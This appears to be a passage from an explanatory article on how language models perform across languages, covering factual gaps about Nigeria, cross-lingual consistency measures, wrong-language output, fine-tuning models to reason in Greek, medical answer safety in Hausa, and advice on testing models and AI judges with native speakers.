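Newer models still have gaps in local knowledge. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tests them on 100 free-response questions about Nigerian statistics.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 26% | 21% | 25% | 24% |

Both models got most of the questions wrong in every language, including English, so the main problem was missing knowledge of Nigeria. With only 100 questions, most of the differences between languages are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.6's Igbo score is 111% of its English score, which would look excellent in a table like Anthropic's. Claude Opus 5 also graded all the answers, and no person checked its grading.

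English is not always the best baseline, either. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) reports that three popular models performed better at comprehension in several Romance languages than in English, but worse than people in all 12 languages tested.

### Different facts in different languages

A model may give the right answer to a question in English and a wrong one to the same question in Swahili. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures this with a simple formula:

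consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

Consistency is the share of a model's correct English answers that stay correct in the other language. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 claims correctly in English and 76 in Swahili, with 70 correct in both. Its accuracy drops by four points, but ten of its 80 correct English answers become wrong in Swahili, so its consistency is 87.5%. Measuring only whether the answers agree would count the same mistake in both languages as consistent.

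A model's answers can also vary when someone repeats a question in the same language. For *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked four open models each question 20 times and compared how often each answer came up in different languages. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, whose usual formula is:

distance = √(½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m))

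Here p and q are an answer's shares in the two languages, m is their average, and each sum covers all the answers. The distance is 0 if the shares are the same. It is about 0.3 if a model always gives one answer in the first language but gives a different one a fifth of the time in the second.

The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. None of these four languages is low-resource by most definitions. Answers differed most on people's occupations, at 0.41, and least on capital cities, at 0.13. Some of the variation is harmless, since a person can have two occupations and a model may name either.

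A model that recognises true statements may still fail to reject false ones. *SWORD* (2026) describes a test with 500 facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and four distorted versions of each. In Asian languages, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, both from 2024, fell more on the distorted versions than on the true statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 did not have this problem. Most of the models were worse at rejecting nonsensical statements than plausible false ones.

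Some of the inconsistency comes from how models handle names. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, had models translate the names in each question and answer. Models that translated the names correctly also answered more consistently across languages. Adding the subject's English name to the prompt substantially improved both accuracy and consistency, so the models had often learned the fact but did not connect it to the name in the other language.

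Fine-tuning can raise accuracy without making a model more consistent. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct answers, gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training, but not the best consistency. DCO improved consistency most, but the gain did not carry over to answers in the model's own words. Reinforcement learning with rewards shared across languages worked best for such answers and for languages outside the training data, at least when the researchers started from a multilingual model. Continued pretraining slightly helped models trained mainly on one language but made multilingual models worse.

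### Answering in the wrong language

Language models sometimes answer a question partly or entirely in a different language from the user's. According to *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), this is rare in some languages and more common in low-resource ones.

When this happens, the model often has a suitable word available. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examines Qwen3-8B at points where a token from the wrong language was among the likely next tokens. The wrong-language token was the most probable 57% of the time, so always taking the most probable token would not solve the problem. Yet a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. The paper proposes blocking tokens from unwanted groups of languages while the model writes, without changing its parameters. This would probably be harder for closely related languages such as Tatar and Bashkir, which share an alphabet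 and many words.

The word-translation experiment by Bafna and colleagues suggests why a model's ability carries over to other languages better than its written answers do. In both models, about 92% of the correct final answers had already appeared in another language in an earlier layer. Success in these earlier layers varied much less between target languages than success in the final answer. A model can therefore find the right answer about equally often for two target languages but write it correctly much less often in one of them.

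### Teaching models to reason in Greek

Reasoning ability does not carry over easily between languages either. *PluraMath* (2026), a mathematics test in 18 underrepresented languages, cites earlier findings that translating the question or reasoning through another language does not fully solve the problem.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a different problem in Greek. Models answered many Greek questions correctly but reasoned in English or a mixture of languages, so a user who read only Greek could not check the steps. In August 2026, they reported on fine-tuning four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, each using about 4 billion parameters per token. They trained the models on about 118,000 Greek examples, half of them with written-out reasoning. They also trained the final versions on matching questions and reasoning in English, so that the models would reason in the language of the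 question.

The table shows what happened to Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

| Measure | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.6% | 73.7% | 77.0% |
| Greek reasoning on Greek questions | 0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Requested answer line missing | about 1% | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| Reasons in English when told to, on Greek questions | 100% | 44.8% | 53.9% |

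Accuracy fell from 80.6 to 73.7 after the training, but that drop could be chance. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained an earlier version three times, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the starting values and the order of the examples), it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which is larger than the drop. The change in the language of reasoning was far too large and too stable to be chance.

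Much of the apparent loss came from the format of the answers. The tuned model left out the required final line stating the answer in about a quarter of its responses. In mathematics, its score fell from 92.9% to 83.3%, but among responses with the required line, it got 95.8% right, almost the same as the 96.0% before tuning. A missing line may not matter to someone reading the answer, but it could break an app that relies on it.

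Reinforcement learning fixed most of this. A program rewarded correct answers, the requested format, the right language and finishing within a length limit. A control version trained with random rewards still left out the line 22.1% of the time.

The same training had different side effects on other models. After supervised training, all four models reasoned in Greek on at least 97% of Greek questions. When told to reason in English, the OpenAI model followed the instruction 62.5% of the time and the two NVIDIA models never did. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the training method or from the models' behaviour on ordinary questions.

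Accuracy scores can also be wrong because of the scoring program. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred. The program read it as 17.5. It marked five of six answers in this style wrong although they were right, which was too few to affect the overall results.

### Where mistakes matter

A model that answers medical questions well in English may give dangerous advice in another language. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) reports a test of six models on clinical questions in English and Hausa. Five could run on a clinic's own computers, and the sixth was a leading commercial model. Two raters scored the 128 responses without seeing each other's scores. The highest possible score was 2, and a score below zero meant the answer was harmful.

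| Models | Average, English | Average, Hausa | Harmful, English | Harmful, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 1.57 | −0.03 | 5% | 38% |
| Leading model | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0% | 0% |

One of the local models, MedGemma 4B, has extra medical training but failed to answer most of the Hausa questions in time. The test was small, and no patients received the advice. Safety training can also work less well in some languages than in others.

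The asylum messages from Belgium are closer to actual use. ModernMT's Tigrinya translations were too poor to use, but an average over all 14 languages would have hidden this because the system did much better in most of the others.

Some mistakes are cultural. In Massey University's *AI speaks English*, the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga describes a generated mathematics problem in which a traveller from Britain brings Ceylon tea to Sri Lanka as a gift. Ceylon tea comes from Sri Lanka, so the problem is absurd there even if the sums are right. Ranathunga says that developers often consider a tool successful once it works well in English.

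Bad text can also harm a language community when it spreads online. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) argues that generating text to make up for missing data has sometimes done more harm than good. The machine-translated pages in the Yiddish web collection could cause such harm if later models learn from them. Neither these examples nor the Hausa test measures how often people are harmed.

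### Is the gap closing?

The best argument for relying on general progress is how quickly scores have risen. The next table compares Anthropic's 2025 models, for which it used to publish similar figures, with their 2026 successors. Each score is again a percentage of the model's English score.

| Language | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.4% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
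| Swahili | 78.3% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 96.9% |
| Yoruba | 52.7% | 87.0% | 79.7% | 93.6% |

Scores rose most in the languages where the models had been weakest. The older figures come from a test in 15 languages, including English, and the newer ones from Global-MMLU, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the change of test is unlikely to explain why the score rose by 34 points in Yoruba and by less than two in Spanish.

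Two other results also suggest that stronger models are more reliable. The leading model in the Hausa medical test gave no harmful answers, and professional annotators rated the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro the best translation system at WMT in 2025. For languages like Swahili and Hausa, choosing a stronger model may solve many of the problems that fine-tuning a weaker one is meant to solve.

Smaller languages have much less evidence. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers and professional translators who can produce an exam. Most of the roughly 1,560 languages in the Bible test have no such exam, and existing models could write in very few of those languages. The strongest models also cost more to run and may be unavailable to a clinic with a poor internet connection.

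In a test summarised by the United Nations University, the performance gap between high-resource and low-resource languages widened as documents got longer. Models had to find facts inserted into books in 26 languages and list the most frequent words in long texts. A good result on short exam questions may therefore not hold for a long contract or medical record.

### What to test before relying on a model

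Anthropic advises developers to test Claude in any language they plan to use. The most useful test is to have native speakers check its answers to a random sample of real user requests. The speakers should flag serious mistakes as well as rate overall quality, since one wrong drug dose matters more than several awkward sentences.

The size of the sample limits what a good result can prove. If checkers find no serious mistakes in n randomly chosen answers, the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Fifty answers without a serious mistake are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such answers.

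A program can check some things on a larger scale, such as whether answers are in the right language and format. Asking the same factual questions in English and the target language would reveal facts that the model can give in English but not in the target language. The test should also include false claims, local names and documents as long as those used in practice. Repeating the test several times shows how much the answers vary.

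AI judges need testing too. In the Bashkir study, their average scores for the models ranged from 1.89 to 2.89, while native speakers' ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. Arabov and Khaybullina also found that the judges ranked GPT-2, a 2019 model, above the much newer YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B for correctness of language, while native speakers ranked them the other way round. In the Igbo study, an AI judge gave much higher marks for knowledge than native speakers did.

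*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention AI judges, but only 33 focused on multilingual or low-resource settings. Researchers in those 33 tended to trust the judges too much, and many used only one judge. A developer could first have native speakers grade a few hundred answers, then use an AI judge for the rest only if its grades on those answers are close to the speakers' grades.

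A test result applies only to the model and settings tested. A company that tests Fable 5.2 in Yoruba and then switches to Haiku 5.5 to save money needs to repeat the test, even if the two models seem equally good in English. For a tool that has to answer in one language, Anthropic recommends naming that language in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) instead of letting the model infer it from the user's message.
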